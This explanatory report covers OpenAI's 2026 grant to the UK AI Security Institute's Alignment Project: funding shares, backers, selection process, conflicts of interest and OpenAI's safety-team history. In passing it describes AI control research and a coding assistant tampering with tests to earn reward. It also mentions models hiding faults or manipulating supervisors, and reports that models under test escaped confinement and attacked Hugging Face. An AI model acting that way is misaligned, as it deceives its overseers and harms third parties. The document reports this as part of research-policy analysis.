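# OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project for independent alignment research

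## What did OpenAI give, and to whom?

On 19 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on AI alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, launched the fund in July 2025 with backing from governments, companies and charities. OpenAI valued its grant at about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's announced total of £27 million. The money is for what OpenAI calls independent research, meaning research done outside the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such research may still be influenced by its funders.

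### Alignment, and the institute behind the fund

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful behaviour of their own. This is difficult because developers train a model, largely by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the model may learn something other than what they had in mind. For example, if a company rewards a programming assistant whenever its code passes a set of tests, the assistant may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, which earns the same reward. A misaligned AI pursues goals or acts in ways its developers did not intend. This is a nuisance in a programming assistant, but it becomes a safety problem when the system can act for long periods without supervision, or when people can no longer easily check its work.

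*The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official listing for applicants, lists two research questions, and the fund pays for work on both. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they try to. Researchers usually call this "control". They assume that a system may be misaligned and look for ways to contain it. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions, which is alignment in the narrower sense.

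AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), mainly tests advanced AI systems and informs policymakers about the risks. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, had over 100 technical staff and had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. OpenAI is therefore funding a programme led by a body that tests models like OpenAI's.

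Until February 2025 the institute was called the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications. His first examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Those risks involve people misusing a working system, whereas the Alignment Project concerns systems that themselves depart from what anyone wanted. The institute also works on that problem. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister Narayan (2026) described its research on whether models could evade human control and how prone they are to misaligned actions, and presented the Alignment Project as support for more foundational work on the same problem.

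### What the Alignment Project offers

The UK government announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million in funding. Its announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for companies with commercial alignment products. The credits give researchers free computing power, which matters because many experiments on large models cost more in computing than a university group can afford.

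Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the funders may award more. Universities and nonprofits receive grants, while a for-profit company may instead receive an investment in exchange for equity. Researchers also get help from scientists at the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's answers to applicants' queries, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a "research sponsor" from the institute helps each shortlisted team improve its proposal and usually has monthly calls with the team once the project is running.

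The same document sets out the terms for the researchers. The university or other host organisation signs a funding agreement with "the funder(s)", who cover all eligible costs. They pay monthly in arrears as the project reports on its milestones. Researchers own any intellectual property they develop, but the Alignment Project receives a royalty-free licence to use it, which it can pass on to others.

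The plural "funder(s)" suggests that the fund is more a group of funders sharing one call for proposals than a single pot of money. Narayan called it "a funding consortium". AISI told applicants that only certain funders would consider for-profit companies, that some might add their own scoring methods, and that projects AISI funded directly should be shorter than Alignment Project projects in general.

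Of the contributions to the Alignment Project, Canada's had the clearest limits on where it could be spent. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would give up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research, through a research charity, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) listed the four projects that received awards, all led from Toronto or Alberta, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible second year. CIFAR funded them as four of the sixteen projects in its own research programme. None of the February announcements mentioned a comparable restriction on OpenAI's grant or linked it to particular projects.

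### The February announcement

OpenAI announced its commitment in a statement on its website, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The regulatory news service MLex reported it on 19 February 2026 in *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety*. OpenAI argued that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe. It gave the money in its own name, and its statement does not mention the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and makes separate grants.

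David Lammy, the UK's deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan announced the British side of the news as the AI Impact Summit in India closed. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* is dated 19 February, but its text refers to "today (Friday 20 February)", so both dates are in circulation for one coordinated announcement.

When ministers announced OpenAI's money, they also named Microsoft as another new backer, awarded the Alignment Project's first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, and promised a second round for the summer. The AI Security Institute put the additional funding at £12 million and the new total at £27 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

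On those figures, OpenAI supplied about 21% of the whole fund (£5.6 million of £27 million) and about 47% of the money added that day (£5.6 million of £12 million). The rest of that day's money, about £6.4 million, came from Microsoft and the other contributors. AISI did not break that sum down or say whether any of the original backers had increased their contributions.

The 21% is approximate because sources describe the total differently. OpenAI and the government put it at "over" £27 million in February, but two weeks later Narayan told Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to" £27 million. The February announcements described the money as available, while the fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, later described more than £27 million as already awarded to over 60 projects.

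It is also not quite certain whether the £27 million total includes the AWS credits. Davidson listed them as something the fund would provide in addition to its original £15 million, and AISI told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution" to successful proposals. Both statements suggest that the credits are additional to the £27 million. If they are, and AWS provides the full £5 million, OpenAI's share of the total support is between 17% and 18%. If the £27 million includes the credits, OpenAI's share of the rest is about 25%. A fifth is a fair description of OpenAI's share unless AISI publishes a breakdown.

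### The other backers

Counting AISI itself, the coalition has sixteen named members. Ten were there at the launch and six joined in February 2026.

| | Backers at the launch, July 2025 | Backers added, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AI Security Institute; Canadian AI Safety Institute; UK Research and Innovation; Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | AI Safety Institute of the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
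| Companies | Amazon Web Services; Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Charities, philanthropic funders and investors | CIFAR; Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

The government's February list left out the Canadian AI Safety Institute, while AISI's lists include it. The difference matters little because the Canadian institute's money goes through CIFAR, which is on all the lists.

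Unlike most of the other backers, OpenAI announced the size of its gift. The members' announcements give amounts for only three contributions: OpenAI's £5.6 million, the AWS credits and the Canadian $1 million. Schmidt Sciences (2025), the nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, is typical of the rest. It announced that it was joining a coalition that planned to direct up to $20 million to research, but did not say how much of that money was its own.

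Renaissance Philanthropy's role in the grant is unclear. It is an American nonprofit, founded in 2024, that designs and runs science and technology funds for donors. OpenAI wrote that Renaissance Philanthropy "is supporting the grant's administration", but did not explain what that involves. AISI welcomed it as one of six new partners whose support had brought the total to £27 million. It may have contributed its own money, or it may be on the list because OpenAI's money passes through it, in which case there are five new donors. Routing a company's gift through a nonprofit would fit a fund in which several funders sign agreements directly with universities, but neither OpenAI nor AISI has confirmed that the grant works this way.

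### What remains unpublished

By December 2026 neither OpenAI nor AISI had published the grant agreement, so outsiders could not check who signed it or what conditions, if any, it contained. OpenAI could have contracted with DSIT, with Renaissance Philanthropy or with the universities that host the projects, and a different party would be answerable for the money in each case.

The payment schedule is missing too. OpenAI wrote of "committing" the money and the government of a pledge, so OpenAI may have paid it all at once or may be paying in instalments. The monthly payments in AISI's guidance go to researchers and don't show when OpenAI pays. OpenAI set the sum in dollars and converted it to £5.6 million at the exchange rate of the day, about $1.34 to the pound, so a later payment could be worth somewhat more or less to a British project.

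There is no public figure for Microsoft's contribution. The government referred only to "additional support from Microsoft and others", and trade coverage such as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* added no detail. If the £12 million covers everything the new backers gave, Microsoft gave at most about £6.4 million, and probably a good deal less, because that sum also includes the other new partners' contributions. Any computing credits that AISI left out of the total would be extra.

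Even an upper limit on Anthropic's contribution is hard to work out. The company has backed the fund since its launch, but neither it nor AISI has disclosed an amount. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported in July 2025 that AWS and Anthropic would provide the fund's computing resources. The fund's website now offers researchers credits for using AI models through an API, the interface by which programs send requests to a model. Anthropic may therefore have given access to its models and little or no cash. OpenAI described its own contribution as a $7.5 million grant and did not mention credits.

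## Why did OpenAI say that outside research was needed?

OpenAI gave two main reasons for funding alignment research outside the frontier labs: some useful work does not depend on a lab's models or computing power, and the labs' own methods may stop working as AI systems become more capable. Mia Glaese, then a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued in the UK government's announcement that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone, so the field needed independent teams testing different assumptions. She described the grant as a complement to OpenAI's internal alignment work. That work has a troubled history, which affects how far readers can rely on her description.

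### The argument step by step

OpenAI opened its statement by saying that alignment research must "keep pace and scale diversity". This means that methods for making AI systems safe have to improve as fast as the systems do, and that more people have to try more kinds of ideas. A company that put all its researchers on one promising method could keep pace but neglect diversity.

OpenAI said that frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs the most capable models and a great deal of computing power, which outsiders often struggle to get. In many other kinds of inquiry, it wrote, the labs have no "comparative advantage". In economics, comparative advantage depends on what someone gives up by doing a task, not just on how well they do it. OpenAI's researchers might be slightly better at proving theorems than a university's mathematicians, but a month of that work would take a month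 away from experiments that only a lab can run. The mathematicians have no such experiments to give up, so it makes sense to leave the theorems to them.

The last step in OpenAI's argument is that its own approach might fail. Progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks, may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem itself. If so, today's dominant methods may not scale as the company expects. OpenAI concluded that the field needs foundational outside work that is "uncorrelated", meaning it would not fail for the same reasons as the labs' work.

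Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce the kinds of output that people rate highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people cannot reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves, so current techniques such as this one "will not scale to superintelligence". By 2026 the company treated this as only a possibility, but one to guard against. The UK AI Security Institute also warned, when it announced the first grants, that methods that work on today's models may stop working.

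### Why it matters that approaches fail for different reasons

An invented example shows what "uncorrelated" means here. Suppose one team trains a model on human ratings, and another gives the raters an AI assistant that points out flaws in the model's answers. Both methods depend on somebody noticing the flaws, so both may fail together if the model learns to hide them well enough. A third team works on tasks where the model must supply a mathematical proof that a simple program can check. Its method might fail too, perhaps because few real tasks fit that form, but it wouldn't fail just because the model is good at fooling raters.

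The benefit is easy to calculate. Let each of two approaches fail with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their failures: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the approaches always fail together. The probability that both fail is

p² + r·p(1−p)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated approaches both fail, and the second is the extra risk from shared weaknesses. If p is 0.5, both approaches fail 25% of the time when r is 0 and 45% of the time when r is 0.8.

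If one approach has a 50% chance of working, adding a second, highly correlated approach reduces the chance that both fail only to 45%. An unrelated approach would reduce it by the same amount even with a 10% chance of working, because 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This is a good argument for funding approaches that are unlikely to work, provided that they are unrelated to what the labs are doing.

Nobody knows r for any pair of alignment methods, so the figures illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate the grant's value. The formula also assumes that one success is enough, but in practice a lab would have to notice that its own method had failed and then adopt somebody else's. The failure is harder to notice if the model hides its faults. OpenAI did not commit in its statement to using the outside researchers' findings.

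### Iterative deployment

OpenAI presented outside research alongside its strategy of "iterative deployment", which means increasing its systems' capabilities gradually while strengthening the safeguards. The company releases a model, sees what goes wrong in use, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI argued that this reveals problems early and provides concrete evidence of what works. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, has defended the company's wider research in similar terms. According to Dataconomy, he told the Financial Times that combining research with real-world deployment speeds up feedback and makes the science more rigorous.

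The strategy depends on dangerous failures appearing first in a mild form, while people can still correct them. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that the field would need new approaches for systems that can manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after release. Such a system could pass every round of testing and give developers false confidence.

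An incident in July 2026 partly supports both sides. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes how models that OpenAI was testing escaped their confinement and used the internet to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned about a serious problem before it had built even more capable systems, as a gradual approach should allow. But it learned through an attack on another company, and during testing, before it could get the user feedback that iterative deployment relies on. OpenAI would probably reply that it never proposed to rely on deployment alone, and that it funds foundational research partly for cases in which experience with current models is misleading.

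### Can outsiders get the access they need?

OpenAI's terms for outside researchers support its claim that some work is difficult for them. In April 2026 it announced a fellowship for external safety researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reported that fellows would receive API credits but no access to internal systems. With credits, a researcher can find many kinds of bad behaviour by sending a model thousands of questions and studying the answers. The researcher usually needs more access to trace how the behaviour arose in training or to examine the calculations inside the model. Researchers can do such work on models whose developers publish the underlying files, but the results may not apply to a lab's strongest private model.

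The labs' advantage therefore comes partly from their own choices. Computing power is expensive for everyone, but each lab decides who may examine its models. OpenAI did not discuss wider access in its grant statement. It would probably cite the real risk that someone could steal a model or trade secrets. Still, a fund that pays for cloud computing and API credits does not give outside researchers this access, so some of the most useful experiments can be run only inside the companies.

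Lack of access matters less for other kinds of work. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leadership on preparing for AGI until he left in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he expected to lose some information about the latest systems but thought enough was public to show how urgent the policy problem was. He also gave reasons for working outside the company that OpenAI left out of its 2026 statement. OpenAI's review of publications had become too restrictive for him, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. His argument was mainly about policy research, which he thought benefited from a move outside more often than safety and security work did, though he considered independent work valuable in those fields too.

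### Can theoretical work pay off in time?

OpenAI acknowledged in its statement that AI "may advance very quickly". That is a difficulty for a grant that favours foundational ideas, because researchers have to work out a new theory and test it on real models before companies can build it into the way they train or monitor their own. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, writing that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. The Alignment Project awarded its first grants in February 2026, more than halfway through those four years.

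After Jan Leike, co-leader of the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's approach to safety in a joint post. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, read the post as a shift of emphasis towards testing models under development and away from theoretical approaches to future ones. The 2026 statement is compatible with that shift if OpenAI meant to leave much of the theory to others. That division of labour is less reassuring if the theory turns out to matter most.

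OpenAI argued that foundational research would matter if today's methods fail, and that nobody yet knows which approaches will last. That justifies some spending on theory even if most of it arrives too late. OpenAI could also argue that AI will speed up the research. The Superalignment plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it at large scale, and Dataconomy quoted a later message in which Chen described progress towards "an automated scientist". Faster research would shorten the wait for theory but also bring more capable systems sooner, so the theorists would gain only if alignment research sped up more than the rest of AI research. By December 2026, the fund's first projects had been running for less than ten months, which is too short a time to settle the matter.

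### Do shared funders narrow the field?

The researchers may work in dozens of universities, but they applied to one programme with one published research agenda. If the people who wrote the agenda and reviewed the proposals share a mistaken idea of which research is promising, the mistake could affect many projects at once. The UK AI Security Institute lists two frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, among the programme's backers. Researchers who hope for another grant or a job at a lab may also avoid topics they expect funders to dislike, though nothing in the announcements shows that this has happened.

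OpenAI replied partly that its money does not influence the selection process. It also pointed to the range of subjects in the fund, from computational complexity theory and cryptography to economics and cognitive science. These fields use different tools and ways of thinking, so their projects are less likely to all fail for the same reason than sixty variations on one training method would be. But researchers in different fields can still share assumptions. An economist and a cryptographer might both assume, for example, that developers will be able to tell when a model is trying to deceive them.

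OpenAI's argument, though, depends on whether the outside projects are likely to fail for the same reasons as the labs' own work. Sixty theoretical projects could all fail together and still have been a sensible hedge if the causes were unrelated to the labs' failures. Lab funding weakens the hedge if it draws outside researchers towards the labs' assumptions. A list of backers or disciplines cannot show whether that is happening.

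### The Superalignment team and the 20% promise

OpenAI once planned to do much more of this work itself. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist. The team was to develop ways for AI to help people supervise other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside models, and train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests detected them. Because this work needs a lot of computing power, OpenAI promised the effort 20% of what it had "secured to date", over four years.

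Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its broader research. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

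About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn anonymously that it never received anything close to 20%, and that executives routinely refused its requests for processors beyond the quarterly budget. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources thought that access had worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. One disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

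Saunders later gave the Senate committee the same explanation for the resignations, this time under his own name. More safety researchers had left by August 2024, and Fortune (2024) named eight, including co-founder John Schulman.

OpenAI disputed the scope of its promise. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked the company how it would provide the 20% or, if it would not, what share safety research was getting. OpenAI replied that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company and remained in effect. Altman made the same point on social media, according to NDTV.

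The original wording partly supports OpenAI. The company wrote in 2023 that it expected "many teams" to contribute, so the promise was not to the Superalignment team alone. But it had dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than "safety efforts". Work to stop today's ChatGPT from giving harmful answers would count as a safety effort, but not obviously as work on aligning superintelligence.

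The promise was also smaller than many people thought. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would be 2% of the total if the company's computing power grew tenfold. One of Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI never told the team how to spread that amount over the four years. Because that period runs to July 2027, OpenAI could still keep the literal promise, even though the team that was its "chief basic research bet" closed without the resources its members expected.

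This history strengthens the case for outside research but weakens OpenAI's account of its own role in alignment work. A company can cut an internal team's computing power at the next quarterly review, while a university group with a signed grant is better protected. But if the grant is meant to complement strong internal work on long-term alignment, the Superalignment episode is a reason to ask for evidence that such work continues.

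### Later changes to the safety teams

Two more teams closed before or around the time of the grant, though neither was a direct replacement for Superalignment. Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI, closed when he left in October 2024. His economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. He wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI and that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He also praised the company's growing investment in safety culture, so his criticism on leaving was milder than Leike's.

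Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that the company had closed this team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the change in the same month as its grant to the Alignment Project. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the move a routine reorganisation, and a spokesperson said the staff would do similar work in other roles.

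OpenAI described Mission Alignment as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, and Platformer likewise reported that its purpose was to promote that mission. The Next Web and Gizmodo both treated the team as Superalignment's successor, which makes the timing of its closure look worse than it was. Seven people in that role could not have replaced Superalignment's technical group of about 25, so the closure is weak evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI was doing when it made the grant.

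The changes of July 2026 affected technical safety work more directly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Chen had placed the safety teams under Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Glaese, who had presented outside research as a complement to OpenAI's own, was now responsible for much of the company's safety work. Combining safety and research fits OpenAI's view that safety work should be "tightly integrated" with building models. It also means that safety staff report to an executive who is responsible for research progress.

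In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Constantin that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both accounts say that senior staff lead separate subjects, but they disagree on whether a single team still exists. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, among the year's other departures.

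### What OpenAI says it does now

In its February statement OpenAI wrote that it invests heavily in alignment and devotes much of its internal effort to "scalable methods", which keep working as models improve. It gave no budget, staff numbers or share of computing power. The company's later publications give a rough idea of the work. In late October and early November 2026 OpenAI's *Safety* page listed an article on detecting misalignment in frontier models, a revised version of the document that describes how its models should behave, and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Most of the listed items concern models already in use or close to release, which is consistent with the company's commitment to iterative deployment. The list does not show how much longer-term research OpenAI does without publishing it.

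The OpenAI Foundation later made a broader case for outside work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba recalled that the early OpenAI team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He still called alignment critical, but "only one part of the puzzle", which also included defences against engineered pandemics and cyber-attacks. He wanted independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. In February, OpenAI had valued outsiders chiefly as a source of different ideas. Zaremba also wanted them to check the companies' work, which requires more access to the models than most theoretical research does.

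## How were the projects chosen, and could OpenAI influence them?

AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. According to its published timetable, it made the largest cut five months before OpenAI announced its grant. OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection, and no public evidence contradicts this. But AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and one of the fund's advisers chairs OpenAI's safety committee. In its guidance for applicants and its February announcement, AISI did not name the members of its final panels or say when an adviser or funder with a conflict of interest would have to step aside.

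### From 800 applications to 60 projects

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. The funded teams came from only eight countries.

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed up to five pieces of relevant earlier work. Research sponsors, the AISI scientists who would later help the shortlisted teams, judged the quality of these proposals.

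Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to respond to applicants a week later. It has not said whether it kept to that schedule. If it did, the sponsors had seven days to reject about 700 proposals, and that speed may have favoured ideas and researchers they already knew.

The 101 shortlisted teams then had about a month to write a full application with a sponsor's help. The sponsor could advise on the method, risks and budget, and on how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a "moderation board" assessed the applications. AISI had told applicants that an assessment panel would make recommendations and a "Selection Board Panel" would make the funding decisions, so the moderation board is probably the Selection Board Panel under another name.

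The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept each team's sponsor off the final assessment panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since a scientist who has spent weeks improving a proposal may want it to win. The rule addressed this conflict of interest inside AISI but did not cover the fund's donors or outside advisers.

### What the reviewers looked for

AISI judged whether each proposal addressed the fund's research questions, had a realistic plan for the time and money requested, and went beyond small improvements to existing work. Applicants had to promise "clear, tangible outputs" and explain how somebody would use them. Reviewers also considered the team's ability to deliver, its track record and whether its budget was reasonable.

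A proposal had to pass on all five criteria. When an applicant asked which mattered most, AISI replied that it judged applications as a whole. It added that those most likely to succeed were relevant, feasible, useful in practice, technically sound and novel, which covers nearly all the criteria.

These criteria don't fit well with OpenAI's wish to support "blue-sky" ideas, which are often the hardest to show in advance are feasible and useful. AISI did say that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between early and long-term results, and a mathematician could presumably count a theorem as a tangible output. But an unusual idea from somebody with no track record had a poor chance, and AISI told people changing careers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field.

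### Who could apply, and on what terms

Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply if they passed financial and legal checks. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one. Independent researchers could also apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive the money. Applicants could have other funding for the same project if they declared it, and AISI did not exclude people already funded by an AI company.

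DSIT published a standard agreement for the projects it funds, but warned that researchers funded by other coalition members might sign agreements with different terms. Nobody has published a separate agreement for OpenAI-funded projects, if one exists, so DSIT's terms are only a guide to what those researchers may have signed.

The DSIT agreement gives the department a free licence to use the researchers' work in support of other projects, including by copying, publishing and selling it. DSIT could pass these rights to OpenAI or anyone else, but contributing to the fund doesn't automatically give OpenAI any right to the results.

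AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the type of project. It expected more restrictions where a venture capital investor had commercial information to protect, and advised researchers to raise the matter with their sponsor. The DSIT agreement does not require researchers to get approval before publishing, and it lets research grants cover the cost of publishing results. Researchers must acknowledge the department's support and may not disclose its confidential information.

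The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, is studying whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. It promised to make its results open-source and named DSIT as the source of its funding.

Once a project starts, DSIT reviews it monthly and may then change the performance measures or cut, increase or end the grant. Either side can leave with 30 working days' notice. Researchers must tell DSIT before they accept outside money for the project, and DSIT may refuse to allow it, so the department could block extra money from OpenAI. The agreement limits OpenAI's influence partly by giving more control to DSIT, a government department that has its own policies to defend and can also influence research.

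### OpenAI's claim that it did not affect the selection

OpenAI wrote that its grant did not create a selection process or "influence the existing process". It said the money would instead let the fund support more "already-vetted, high-quality projects" in the current round.

The dates mostly support this account. AISI published its research priorities and opened applications in July 2025, when OpenAI was not yet a backer. The shortlist was due in September, full proposals in October and final decisions by 19 November. By the time OpenAI announced its grant, AISI had what OpenAI called "a large pool of proposals that have undergone expert review".

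AISI announced the winners three months after it had planned to tell applicants, and neither AISI nor OpenAI explained the gap. It is also not public when OpenAI agreed to pay, so its talks about the grant may have overlapped with the final decisions. But unless OpenAI had a role long before it became a backer, it could have affected only which of the 101 shortlisted proposals received money, because AISI's own staff had already rejected the other 700 or so.

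OpenAI also had a formal way to take part in the selection. AISI told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions, so the rules allowed a backer to choose projects it liked.

OpenAI's statement that it left the selection process unchanged doesn't strictly rule out that it scored proposals, because scoring by funders was already part of that process. The more natural reading is that OpenAI took no part in the selection, and no source suggests that it scored, ranked or vetoed a proposal. AISI or OpenAI could remove the doubt by saying whether OpenAI staff saw the applications.

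It is also unclear which projects OpenAI's money pays for. DSIT pays for the Tübingen project and CIFAR for the four Canadian ones, so the backers divided at least some of the projects among themselves. None of the February announcements explained how they did this, or whether OpenAI had a say in which projects it funded.

### How many extra projects did the money pay for?

If the fund's £27 million went to 60 projects, the average project received £450,000, and OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for about 12 of them. Without OpenAI's money, AISI would have funded about 48 of the 101 shortlisted proposals (48%) instead of 60 (59%).

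This is a rough estimate, partly because the £27 million may include the AWS credits. If it does, the average cash grant is smaller and OpenAI's money would fund more projects.

The average is also slightly higher without the four Canadian projects, which received smaller awards. CIFAR's $165,000 grants are worth about £90,000 each if they are in Canadian dollars.

| Assumption | Average grant | Projects that £5.6 million would pay for |
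|---|---|---|
| All £27 million is cash for 60 projects | £450,000 | 12 |
| £5 million of the total is computing credits | £367,000 | 15 |
| The four Canadian projects are left out | £476,000 | 12 |
| Every extra grant is at the usual maximum | £1,000,000 | 5 |
| Every extra grant is at the usual minimum | £50,000 | 112 |

The last two rows are extremes, but the extra projects may not have cost the average amount. They would have been the proposals ranked just too low to be funded without the extra money, and AISI has not published its ranking or the size of every grant.

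The fund could also have spent new money on longer or larger projects rather than on more projects. AISI had recommended that projects it funded directly should last four to six months. The Tübingen grant runs for two years and pays for five full-time researchers. Some of the extra £12 million may have gone towards making projects longer or larger in this way.

The estimate of 12 also assumes that nobody else would have provided the money. If there was a one-in-four chance that another donor would have given the same sum, OpenAI's expected contribution falls from 12 projects to nine. AISI was able to attract other donors, since several joined at the same time as OpenAI. But 41 shortlisted proposals received nothing. Some may have failed the final review, while others may have gone unfunded because the donors had not supplied enough money.

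Some of the 12 teams might also have found money elsewhere. An established professor with a good proposal can apply to other funders, though perhaps not in time to start the same year. Twelve is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of projects OpenAI's grant made possible than to a best guess, unless the extra projects were unusually cheap.

### The advisory board

The fund has seven outside advisers, two of whom have other roles that could conflict with advising it. One is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company, so Kolter oversees safety at a company that gives money to the fund he advises.

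Transformer reported that Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, was one of the advisers when the fund launched in July 2025. OpenAI became a backer seven months later, so his appointment was not a reward for the grant. No source shows whether Kolter encouraged OpenAI to contribute, though doing so would hardly be improper.

As an adviser, he could in principle steer the fund towards work that OpenAI would find useful, or away from work that might embarrass it. But his committee's job is to ask whether OpenAI is safe enough, so his role there does not only give him a reason to protect the company. Outsiders can't tell how he has handled the two roles. The fund's website and the government's February announcement both list him by his university post, without mentioning OpenAI.

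Yoshua Bengio, a well-known AI researcher at the Université de Montréal who advises the fund, has a more direct conflict because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI used LawZero's project, an attempt to design an AI system that is safe from the start, as the first of three examples in its February announcement. It identified Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he advises the fund.

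LawZero may well have won on merit. It would be odd to exclude a serious alignment organisation because its founder is prominent enough to advise AISI. Funders usually handle such conflicts by keeping the adviser out of any discussion of the application, and AISI may have done so.

How much the conflicts matter depends on what the advisers do. The UK government wrote that the board "led" the project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a smaller role, saying the advisers "guide the direction and research focus". AISI's guidance to applicants describes each step of the selection and includes no role for the advisers. If the guidance is complete, Kolter and Bengio could influence which subjects the fund favours but did not vote on individual proposals. AISI could still have invited advisers onto the final panels, whose members it has not named.

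The other advisers make it less likely that the board would favour OpenAI. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, a competitor that is not among the fund's backers. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain misaligned AI. Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar are academics. The advisers' scientific preferences may matter more than their employers, because an adviser can favour a kind of research without any financial interest in it. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praised the fund's pursuit of "provable guarantees", or mathematical proof that a method works.

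AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but it did not say whose conflicts it meant or what it would do about them. The DSIT agreement requires grantees to manage their own conflicts of interest, but its section on conflicts does not apply to advisers or donors.

The OpenAI Foundation was more open about a similar overlap. Paul Christiano advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the Foundation appointed him to its board, it said he would withdraw from "all OpenAI-related matters" and all model evaluations in his government job. The same announcement names Kolter as committee chair but does not mention his role at the Alignment Project. AISI could resolve most of the uncertainty about Kolter and Bengio by publishing a similar statement about them.

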